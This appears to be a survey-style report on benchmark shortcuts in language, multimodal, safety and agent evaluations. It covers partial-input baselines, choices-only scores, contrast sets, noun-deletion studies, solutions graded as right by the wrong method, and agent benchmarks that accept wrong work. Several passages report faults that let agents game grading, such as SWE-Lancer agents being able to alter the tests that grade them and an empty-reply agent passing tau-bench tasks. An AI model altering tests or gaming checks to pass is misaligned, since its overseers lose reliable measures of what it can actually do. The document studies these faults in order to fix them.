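Reading-comprehension tests supply a passage and ask questions about it, so hiding the passage should make the questions impossible to answer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find faults in language datasets, reports that in 2018 Kaushik and Lipton used models that saw only part of the input and still beat the best reading models of the time on several datasets. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists similar tests in which a program found answers from the question alone, the passage alone or a single sentence.

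A benchmark has different faults depending on whether a model can answer from the question alone or from the passage alone. A model that answers correctly from the question alone may have learned the fact in training, in which case the benchmark is measuring memory. If it answers correctly from the passage alone, it must be relying on where answers tend to occur or what they look like, because it hasn't been given the question.

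### Hidden pictures

MMMU is a set of 11,500 college-level questions about charts, maps, diagrams and other images. According to *MMMU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced its successor, language models could answer some of the questions without the images. In some cases the image had little to do with the question. In others a person would have needed the image, but a model could work out the answer from the options and its general knowledge.

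Brown and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 847 multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set without the images, and it got 52.3% right. After correcting for guessing among four options, that is about 36% of the questions. This weakens the case that MMMU measures "multimodal understanding", but MMMU is also meant to test college-level knowledge, and GPT-4o presumably needed that knowledge to answer.

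Brown and colleagues separated the effect of a model's prior knowledge from the effect of patterns in the benchmark. They first prompted a language model, Qwen2-7B, with the questions and options but no pictures. They then trained it on four fifths of the test items, again without pictures, and scored it on the remaining fifth. The prompted score reflects knowledge from the model's earlier training, and the difference between the scores reflects patterns it learned from the other test items. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model assigned to the right option. Numerical answers earn partial credit for being close.

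| Benchmark | Prompted, no picture | Trained, no picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench have the largest differences, and both use questions generated from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one. These patterns arose unintentionally. Real rooms are regular, so when the same template question is repeated across hundreds of them, a model can use the regularity to guess the answer without seeing the room.

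Prompting alone would not have revealed this. The prompted model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, about the same as on MMStar, a benchmark of questions selected because they need the image. Training raised the score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

A model can also learn these patterns without seeing any test items. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so the higher score is weak evidence of better spatial understanding.

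The differences in the table are less exact than they look. The difference for CV-Bench varied from about 13 to 18 points depending on the run and scoring rule. For MMMU, it is slightly negative when scored by probability but +5.4 when scored by correct answers, which is about the same as MMStar's. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the MMMU result as a minimum, since a better classifier might find a larger difference.

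MMMU-Pro seems easier than MMMU to answer from the options alone. It excludes questions that language models could answer without the image and increases the number of options to ten, but Chandak and colleagues still got 51% on it without the image or the question. The additional wrong options are a likely cause, as in MMLU-Pro, although this result isn't strictly comparable with the MMMU experiment, which used a different model and different training data.

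### A test of hazardous knowledge

Shortcuts usually make a model look more capable than it is, which in a safety test can make it look more dangerous. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 four-option questions, a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers use it to check whether a model has too little of this knowledge to be dangerous.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant of hazardous information if they removed it from the training data. To check that their test, WMDP, measured knowledge, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. Memorised test items can't explain all of this, because one of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP was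 published.

All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.8% of the total. If their successes had been independent, they would have all been right on only about 14%, so something in the options led all three to the right answer. O'Brien and colleagues classed these as shortcut questions and scored their own models separately on the remaining 868. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained enough terms from a blocklist, while their weak filter used a classifier to restore some of those documents in the last stage of training.

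| Training data | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The model trained on strongly filtered data scored 15 points above chance on the full test, but less than 10 points above chance on the remaining 868 questions. The full test therefore overstated how much hazardous knowledge the model had despite the filtering.

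"Shortcut" is probably too simple a name for the 405 questions, which seem to be a mixture of questions with giveaway wording and questions that a model with knowledge of the subject can answer from the options alone. The strong filter, which removed biology from the training data, cut accuracy above chance by about half both on these questions (from 48 points to 24) and on the others (from 18 points to 10). It should have made little difference to the 405 if superficial clues alone were enough to answer them. One of the published examples asks what an enzyme does in influenza viruses, and someone who knows virology could probably pick the correct description without reading the question.

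A high choices-only score from a strong model is always ambiguous, because it may come from detecting a difference in style, recognising a true statement or inferring the missing question. Classifiers with no knowledge, like the one with six features, can isolate the effect of style. Another way to isolate it is to compare models that differ in knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues could do because they had trained their own.

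### Clues that the test misses

A simple classifier avoids that ambiguity but misses clues that a better one would find. On SNLI, the six features reach an AUC of only 0.591, although sentence B alone is enough to get about 70% of the three-way labels right. Words like "sleeping" and "outdoors" are strong clues, but none of the six features records them.

No classifier given only part of the input can find a clue that depends on the hidden part. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each sentence in SNLI. The two code words in a pair always identified the label together, but each word alone appeared equally often with all three labels. A model that sees both sentences can get every item right by learning nine combinations of code words, without understanding the sentences. Testing a model on either sentence alone would not reveal this problem, because a single code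 word gives no information about the label.

Similar clues also appear in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier given only sentence B got 70.1% of items right. Adding the last noun of sentence A raised accuracy to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items that had seemed to need the whole of sentence A. In one of these, sentence B is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", probably because children near cameras in SNLI's captions are usually smiling.

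Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable for "camera", since people tend to smile at cameras and a person might make the same guess. But they would still be guessing what the rest of the sentence contains, and the task is supposed to require reading it.

If a classifier that sees only part of each item scores near chance, that rules out only the clues this classifier could have learned from that part. The set of items flagged as too easy can also change with the model used. When Brown and colleagues compared a language model with a simpler classifier on the same benchmarks, the two mostly flagged different questions.

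An experimenter can't test for every clue and has to think of each one before checking for it. shash42, a co-author of the choices-only study, suggests giving a benchmark's code and data to a coding agent and asking it how to raise the score with little effort. On a recent project, the shortcuts that OpenAI's Codex found led shash42's team to redesign the whole evaluation. That is one informal report, but an agent that reads complete items could notice clues that depend on two parts of the input, such as the number of words that sentences A and B share.

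## Do models use the shortcuts that items allow?

A partial-input test can show that an item has a shortcut, but not that a particular model used it. Srikanth and Rudinger compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that contain clues. A person who sees only half of each example has to rely on the clues, but the same person may learn to do the task properly if they see the whole example.

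### Items on which the shortcut fails

The most direct check is to write items for which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models answered "entailment" whenever every word of sentence B also appeared in sentence A. This shortcut gives the right answer when A is "The judge was paid by the actor" and B is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when A is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

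"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, on HANS, a diagnostic set of 30,000 items made from templates. The overlap rule, under which a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, is right on half of the items and wrong on the other half. All four models almost always got the first half right, but they mostly scored below 10% on the second half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on items where the subject and object had changed places.

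A model that only had trouble with the grammar would have scored near 50%, so scores this low are strong evidence that the models followed the rule. The rule would have helped them during training, because among the MultiNLI training pairs where A contains every word of B, it is right 2,158 times and wrong 261 times. But such pairs are a tiny part of MultiNLI, so the HANS results don't show how much of a model's MultiNLI score came from the rule.

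HANS tests for a shortcut that someone has already thought of. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. The makers of a benchmark take some of its test items and edit each one slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, one item says that an astronaut followed a normal career path "once" NASA had picked her, and the edited version says "before". When the answer changes, any clue in the unchanged wording points to the wrong answer.

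Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, with several versions of each item, and the models' scores fell by up to 25%. They also measured consistency, which is how often a model got every version of an item right. This measure is severe because a model that gets 90% of items right, with its mistakes spread at random, would get all versions right only 66% of the time if each item had four. A low score on a contrast set shows that a model lacks something the task requires, but a high score can't confirm that the model has the ability, since nobody can write every possible variation.

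Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used the same kind of edit to test whether models were relying on the clues in sentence B. They selected items that a simple model had got right, in most cases without needing A, and rewrote A so that the label changed. In one SNLI item, B is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original A, she is walking an ox in a green field, and in the new one, she is riding it through the Sahara. A model that judged from B alone would still answer "contradiction".

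RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, averaged over six kinds of label change. A program that only counts words and short phrases got 16%. So RoBERTa was using sentence A most of the time, even though its training data was full of clues. It still relied on them to some extent, since it had scored 91% on the normal SNLI test and got only 42% right when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Some of the drop may come from debatable labels, because the two people who labelled the edited items didn't always agree.

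A follow-up with more tasks, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), was less reassuring. It concluded that models trained on full inputs may still rely on these clues, depending on the task and dataset.

### Removing the nouns

All of that work is on models that are now several generations old. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, some released this year, on sentence pairs with words deleted. Their main experiment removed every noun from both sentences. "Two children are eating soup in a kitchen" becomes "Two are eating in a", and "The kitchen is empty" becomes "The is empty". A person could hardly label that pair, so a model that still gets many such items right must be using something other than the full meaning of the sentences.

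To compare models with different starting scores, they calculate how much of its performance above chance a model retains:

R = 100 × (perturbed accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

R is the percentage of a model's above-chance accuracy on the original ("clean") items that remains on the altered ("perturbed") ones. An R of 100 means that the alteration did not lower accuracy, and an R of 0 means that accuracy fell to chance. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MultiNLI with the nouns and 72.8% without them. Chance is 33.3%, so R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3)/(87.8 − 33.3), or about 72%.

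They compared MultiNLI with ANLI, an inference test whose writers had to write sentences that fooled strong models of the time. This removed many of the usual clues. The table gives accuracy on the original items and R after the nouns were removed.

| System | MultiNLI, original | MultiNLI, R | ANLI, original | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on the task) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
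| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly all retained between 36% and 72% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models had results similar to each other's on both tests.

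Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before it answers, retained about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Every other system retained more on MultiNLI. The ratio was about 1.6 for Mistral and just under 2 for Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis slightly overstate the difference when they write that all the others retained at least twice as much. Grok still differs from the others, but it is one model tested on 400 items per task, so its result can't show that reasoning models in general behave differently.

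On items without nouns, models tend to fall back on one answer, and DeepSeek gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI items. For models that reveal a score for each possible answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek's R from 22% to 49%. Grok's and Mistral's figures may also be too low, because those models gave only their answers and the correction couldn't be applied.

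Clues may not explain the gap between the two tests, because MultiNLI and ANLI also differ in other ways. Deleting numbers reduced the four open-weight models' above-chance performance by at most 4% on MultiNLI, but by 29–35% on ANLI. ANLI evidently depends more on specific facts, which may also be why deleting the nouns hurts performance more there.

### Memory or clues?

MultiNLI has been on the internet for years, so the models could also have seen its items in training and recognised them from fragments. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little sign of this. The OLMo models' training data is public. A search of a slightly earlier version found the first sentence of 21% of MultiNLI items, and of more than 70% of the items in two of ANLI's three parts. If exposure helped models cope with missing words, they should have done better on ANLI.

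They also made 80 comparisons, across models, tests and kinds of damage, between items whose first sentence was in the OLMo data and items whose first sentence wasn't. Seven showed a difference larger than the margin of error, in both directions, and about four would be expected by chance. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule it out for every model, because the search could find only exact copies and nobody outside the companies knows what GPT-4o or Grok were trained on.

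One test for clues used a simple classifier trained on sentence B to divide MultiNLI into items the classifier got right and items it got wrong. If models were relying on the clues in B, removing nouns should have hurt their performance less on the first group. For OLMo 3 32B, the drop was 7.5 points smaller on that group. But deleting everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", hurt its performance more on the first group. Qwen and the smaller OLMo model showed the same reversal. The other five models mostly didn't show the pattern on MultiNLI, and removing nouns hurt GPT-4o's performance more on the items with clues.

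The best evidence comes from 368 new items that no model could have memorised. Most start from sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Two language models that weren't among the eight being tested wrote a second sentence for each label. For 168 items they followed MultiNLI's instructions, and for 148 they had to avoid its best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs came from successive versions of the same article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items whose labels agreed.

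| What the model saw | Measure | Items in MultiNLI's style | Items without the usual clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentences | Accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| No nouns | R | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | R | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the clue-free ones when the nouns were removed. When small words, including negations, were removed instead, the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. Memorization can't explain either result. There are few items, one volunteer labelled most of them, and the clue-free sentences are longer, but it is hard to explain the reversal unless the models were using the negations as clues.

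This shows that current models can use the clues, including GPT-4o and Grok, which had shown no such effect on MultiNLI itself. It is weaker evidence that models use the clues when sentences are complete, because deleting the nouns is also a partial-input test, though a milder one than deleting a whole sentence. A model that can no longer work out what the sentences mean has only the clues left to use.

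The first row of the table is more relevant to ordinary scores. With complete sentences, the models were right on 93–98% of the clue-free items, and the clues added between 0.8 and 5 points. A model that needed the clues would have done far worse without them. These items are easy, though, and the clues might help more on harder ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models can draw the inference without a clue, but that MultiNLI scores don't show whether a model does this or follows the clues, because both approaches score high.

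A model may retain its performance because it already knows the subject, rather than because the wording contains clues. The same study deleted words from the evidence passages in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and then removed the passages altogether. On the yes/no questions, five models still kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, this time measured by AUC. A simple classifier couldn't usefully predict the answers from the questions alone, so the most likely explanation is that the models already knew the biology.

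### Guessing the missing question

A high choices-only score doesn't show whether a strong model spotted a surface clue or worked out the missing question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tried to tell these apart by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer.

In one study, twelve models received the answer options from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA without the questions. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. One of the researchers then sorted 180 pieces of reasoning from three of the models by strategy. Some of the reasoning was plainly superficial, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, looked for what the options had in common, or guessed the question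 and answered it. When the models guessed an ARC question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly.

A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, so Balepur and colleagues ran some checks. They found, for example, that the reasoning mentioned clues they had planted, such as duplicate options. They treat the reasoning as "soft evidence", which seems right. Experimenting on the item gives stronger evidence. In one ARC question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle.

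*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) turns this idea into an automatic check. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) each see only the options, choose one, and then guess the question. Another model judges whether the guessed question is close enough to the real one that someone who could answer one could probably answer the other. If at least two of the three models choose correctly but guess a different question, the tool flags the item as having a shortcut.

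Suppose the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model that picks the can because it is the only drink has used a surface clue. If it picks the can because the other three don't belong in a recycling bin, it has more or less inferred that the question is which item does belong there, and the tool counts that as legitimate.

To validate the matching step, a person compared the real and guessed questions for 271 items. The GPT-5 judge agreed with this person 82% of the time, whereas labeling every item unflawed would have matched the person's labels 64% of the time. Two people agreed with each other on 84% of a sample of 50 items, so the judge agrees with a person nearly as often as a second person would.

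That validates the judgement that two questions match, but not the inference that a model used a shortcut when they don't. A model that recognises three of the options as false can choose the fourth without inferring the question, and the tool would flag the item even though the model had used real knowledge. The tool can also miss shortcuts. The models guess the question after they have chosen an answer, so one could pick the soda can as the odd one out and then guess that the question was about recycling. A model that has memorised the item can also reproduce the question, and the tool would pass it as legitimate.

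These problems matter most for TruthfulQA. The three models could answer 83% of the sampled items from the options alone, but the tool flagged only 6%. The tool also found that 47% of the items appear online with their answers, so models working out the question can't fully explain the gap.

### Why flagged items don't look easier

With the questions visible, ten models averaged 77% across twelve benchmarks on both the flagged items and the rest. If the models were using surface clues, one would expect them to score higher on the flagged items. But when Balepur and colleagues split the same items by whether the three models could answer them from the options alone, the ten models scored 84.5% on the items answerable that way and 69.0% on the others.

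Both results can be true because the second division puts two kinds of item together. The three models could answer about 49% of the items from the options alone, and the tool flagged about 12%. That leaves about 37% of the items that they answered from the options while also guessing the question. The published averages imply roughly the following:

| Group | Share of items | Accuracy with the question |
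|---|---|---|
| Answered from the options, question guessed | 37% | about 87% |
| Answered from the options, question not guessed (flagged) | 12% | 77% |
| Not answered from the options | 51% | 69% |

The items in the top row are probably about well-known facts. If the four options are enough to infer the question, the question is likely to be easy. The tool includes this easiest group in "the rest" when it compares them with flagged items, which raises the average for the rest to about the same 77% as for flagged items. Flagged items are 8 points easier than the items in the bottom row alone.

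Those 8 points are consistent with some use of surface clues, but they don't measure it precisely, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many of their items the tool flags. If each benchmark counts equally, the difference shrinks to 3 points, with an average of 73% on the flagged items and 70% on the items that nobody could answer from the options. Leaving out the flagged items didn't change the ranking of the ten models.

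Choices-only accuracy therefore seems to greatly overstate how much models gain from surface clues when they can also see the question. The exact gain is still unknown. Measuring it would require removing the clue from each flagged item, as with the gas stove, and checking how far accuracy falls when models see the question.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Many newer benchmarks have no answer options, so the model has to produce a number, a formula or a name. A shortcut is then a way of solving the problem, such as trying values until one fits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) graded how models reached their answers to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a solution invalid if the answer is right but a shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem was meant to test.

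The share of solutions that their judges flagged rose steeply with difficulty, from 2.2% for common textbook problems to 28.3% for Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. These percentages cover all solutions, including wrong ones, because the judges didn't know which answers were right. The share of correct answers that they flagged varied a lot between models. The table gives some of the results for the Olympiad-level and HLE problems combined.

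| Model | Answers right | All solutions flagged | Right answers flagged | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first by the usual score but third if only unflagged answers count. Weaker models had more of their solutions flagged, mainly because they guessed when they were stuck. GPT-4.1's guesses were rarely right, and stronger models guessed correctly more often.

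The format of the answer seems to matter as well. PHYBench, whose answers are usually formulas, is a hard test, but judges flagged only 16% of its solutions, compared with 42% for the mathematics part of HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because a whole number is easier to find by trial than a formula. If so, benchmark makers make shortcuts more likely whenever they choose an answer format that is easy to check.

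### How the judges decided

People with PhDs in the relevant subjects set the standard by labelling 300 solutions without knowing what an earlier automatic check had decided. They called 35.2% of the solutions invalid. The researchers then prompted a panel of three models to apply the same rules, and revised the prompts to fit some of these labels. They did not let any model judge its own work.

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, only about 10 points more than the 65% it would have reached by calling every solution valid. It missed 40 of the 103 solutions that the experts called invalid and flagged 32 of the 190 that the experts accepted. Ren and colleagues stress the misses and treat all their percentages as lower bounds. They also used another method to estimate the true rates for the three strongest models, and these estimates were higher than the automatic counts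 in every subject.

But about a third of the panel's flags (32 of 95) fell on solutions that an expert had accepted, so a flag on any one solution is weak evidence against it. The overall rates on hard problems are still probably about right or somewhat low. Only one expert reviewed each solution, so there is no way to tell how often two experts would have disagreed. Small differences between models may not be meaningful. When a panel member wrote the solution, only two judges voted and both had to agree, which may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro.

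### What happened when models were told not to

Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. They tried four versions of the instruction. The mildest explained the grading rule and let the models try cases where that was legitimate. The strictest required them to set out their planned derivation first and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

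| Instruction | Answers right | Solutions flagged | Right and not flagged | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Mildest | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues reason that if the models could have solved these problems properly, blocking the shortcut should have produced more valid solutions. Instead, the models mostly gave up, so the points they lost had not reflected an ability to solve the problems.

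That is fair for the mildest instruction, which lowered accuracy by 1.7 points without reducing the number of valid solutions. It is less fair for the strictest, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 points and the share of correct and unflagged answers by 3.4 points. About two fifths of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers that the judges would have accepted. The strictest instruction evidently kept models from solving some problems they could otherwise solve, especially in physics, where correct and unflagged answers fell from 26.7% to 20.9%.

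Asking for rigour sometimes helped on the easier of the hard problems. One version of the instruction raised the share of correct and unflagged answers to competition mathematics from 51.9% to 56.2%. So a model that had taken a shortcut could, at least sometimes, do without it. But the judges see only the written solution, so a model could also have searched for the answer and then written it up as a derivation.

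### Is search a shortcut?

Scientists search, eliminate and guess all the time, so it would be strange to mark a model down merely for doing the same. Ren and colleagues agree, and their rules depend on how the technique is used in the solution. Trying out candidate roots is fine if trial is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. Going through cases is fine if the solution covers all of them, and so is eliminating the options of a multiple-choice question. They don't accept inferring a general law from a few cases.

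Two of their chemistry examples show the distinction. In one, a model asked to identify a metal salt derives an equation from the data, tries iron, and uses the equation to exclude the alternatives. In the other, a model remembers thallium sulfate, finds that it contains the right proportion of metal, and stops without calculating the proportion for thallium carbonate or thallium nitrate. Both answers are correct, but the second model doesn't show that its answer is the only one that fits.

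Their main mathematical example is much less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root to estimate the primes' size, tested nearby odd numbers, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this invalid because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so a matching product proves the answer. The solution therefore looks legitimate under their own rule about conclusive checks.

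Calling the solution invalid therefore combines two complaints. One is that the solution doesn't show that its answer is correct, which is a fault in any science. The other is that the model didn't use the method the problem's author intended, which matters only if the benchmark is presented as a test of that method. Benchmark makers should accept the six primes if they claim to measure whether a model can solve problems. They have a reason not to if they claim to measure skill in number theory, although they could more easily have chosen a number that makes this kind of search difficult.

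The approach doesn't work for questions that test knowledge, because recalling the answer is the ability being tested. An early version of the judge flagged 75.5% of solutions to such questions. HLE mixes these questions with ones that don't test recall. Ren and colleagues recommend auditing mixed benchmarks one subject at a time and leaving out the subjects that test recall.

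## Can coding and agent tests be passed without doing the task?

Most tests of AI agents grade the result and not the method. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The benchmark gives it a task and an environment to work in, such as a copy of an airline's booking system or a folder of faulty code. When the agent stops, a program checks the result, for example by running the agent's code, comparing a database with the expected one or searching the agent's reply for a stored answer.

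A multiple-choice question can reveal its answer only in its text. In an agent test, the checker may also accept wrong work, or the agent may find the answer in the environment.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can do the tasks if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Outcome validity means that an agent passes if and only if it has done the task.

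Suppose an agent has to correct a shop's website so that it adds sales tax to every order. If a comment in the code already contains the right formula, the agent can copy it, so the task is a poor test of programming. If the checker tries only a $10 order, an agent could pass by adding the tax on $10 to every order. The website would still be wrong, so the outcome isn't valid. Scores can also be too low, either because a task is impossible or because a checker rejects correct work.

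Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won conference awards. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from published reports of faults, advice on software testing and their own experience. Its criteria include whether the agent is completely cut off from the stored answers, and whether it could pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. They then scored ten of the most popular open-source benchmarks against the checklist and ran experiments to confirm the faults. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

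### An agent that does nothing

The best-known example is τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Some airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent passes these tasks if the booking records are unchanged at the end, so an agent that returns only empty replies passes all of them. That agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o, and 6% on the shop tasks.

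GPT-4o scored below 38%, so it must have failed some of the tasks that a silent agent passes, presumably by making changes it should have refused. It may still have handled some of the permitted requests, which a silent agent can't do, so the lower score doesn't show that it was worse at customer service than an agent that does nothing. The baseline does show that a middling score guarantees little. By the formula for the minimum accuracy on the remaining items, an agent that scores 60% on the airline tasks might have passed only (60 − 38)/(100 − 38), or 35%, of the tasks that a silent agent fails.

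Zhu and colleagues use these tasks as their example of poor task validity, but their detailed results list the same fault under outcome validity. The right category depends on what the task is. If the task is to leave the booking alone, a silent agent completes it without knowing anything about tickets, so the fault is in task validity. If the task is to recognise that the ticket can't be changed and tell the customer, a silent agent hasn't completed it but passes the check anyway, so the fault is in outcome validity.

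A do-nothing baseline plays the same role as the "same as at the start" rule in the beaker test, and it takes almost no effort to run. Some benchmark makers now use a similar check while building their items. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, agents must rebuild a program that they can run but whose source code they can't read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the original program had to pass each ProgramBench test and a dummy program had to fail it. This check removes tests that any program would pass, but it can leave in tests that a half-working program would pass.

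The table shows the size of the main scoring errors that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | Agents can alter the tests that grade them | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The test inputs vary too little | 31 points too high |
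| WebArena (using websites) | The checker ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (using a computer) | Real websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

These numbers aren't all comparable. The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show how much an agent could gain from the fault, not that any agent on a leaderboard did. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that an AI system produced, and the OSWorld figure comes from running an actual agent, UI-TARS. The study's headline of errors of "up to 100%" therefore describes how much error the benchmarks allow.

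Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites with known security holes. For one type of attack, the checker accepted a trace in the database log that could appear even if the attack had failed, which raised scores by 32.5%. For another, agents could trigger the success signal without going through the website. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

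Other developers have since adopted the list. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses it to review a new benchmark in which agents try to improve published scientific models. A separate agent computes the scores, and another checks the record of each run for signs of gaming. The review also found a gap, since no human researchers had tried the tasks for comparison.

### Solutions in the bug report

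SWE-bench is the benchmark researchers have examined most closely. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's makers collected bug reports (issues) from twelve popular Python projects, along with the code changes developers made in response. They kept only changes that also modified the project's tests. The agent gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix. The checker then runs tests that failed before the developer's fix and, to catch new damage, tests that passed both before and after it.

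OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500-item version as a more reliable, human-checked subset. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 items and removed those with vague descriptions, overly specific tests or unreliable software setups. These faults all make scores too low, and removing them did not address items that were too easy.

People who write an issue to report a bug sometimes already know how to fix it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several issues in SWE-bench Verified that gave the developer's fix word for word and named the files to change. The study calls using this information "arguably allowable", and a human programmer would certainly use it. But such an item tests whether an agent can carry out a described change, which is much easier than diagnosing the bug.

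*BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, examined whether models succeed more often on bugs with such hints. Of 25 bugs that models failed to fix and whose solutions they hadn't memorised, none had an explicit hint in the issue. But 15 of those 25 required changes to several files, while 49 of the 61 bugs that models fixed required changes to only one. Because the unsolved bugs were also harder in this way, the comparison can't show how much the hints helped.

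### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Developers write tests to catch the mistakes they expect, but an agent may make others. *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* calls patches "plausible but incorrect" when they pass the tests but don't do what the developers wanted.

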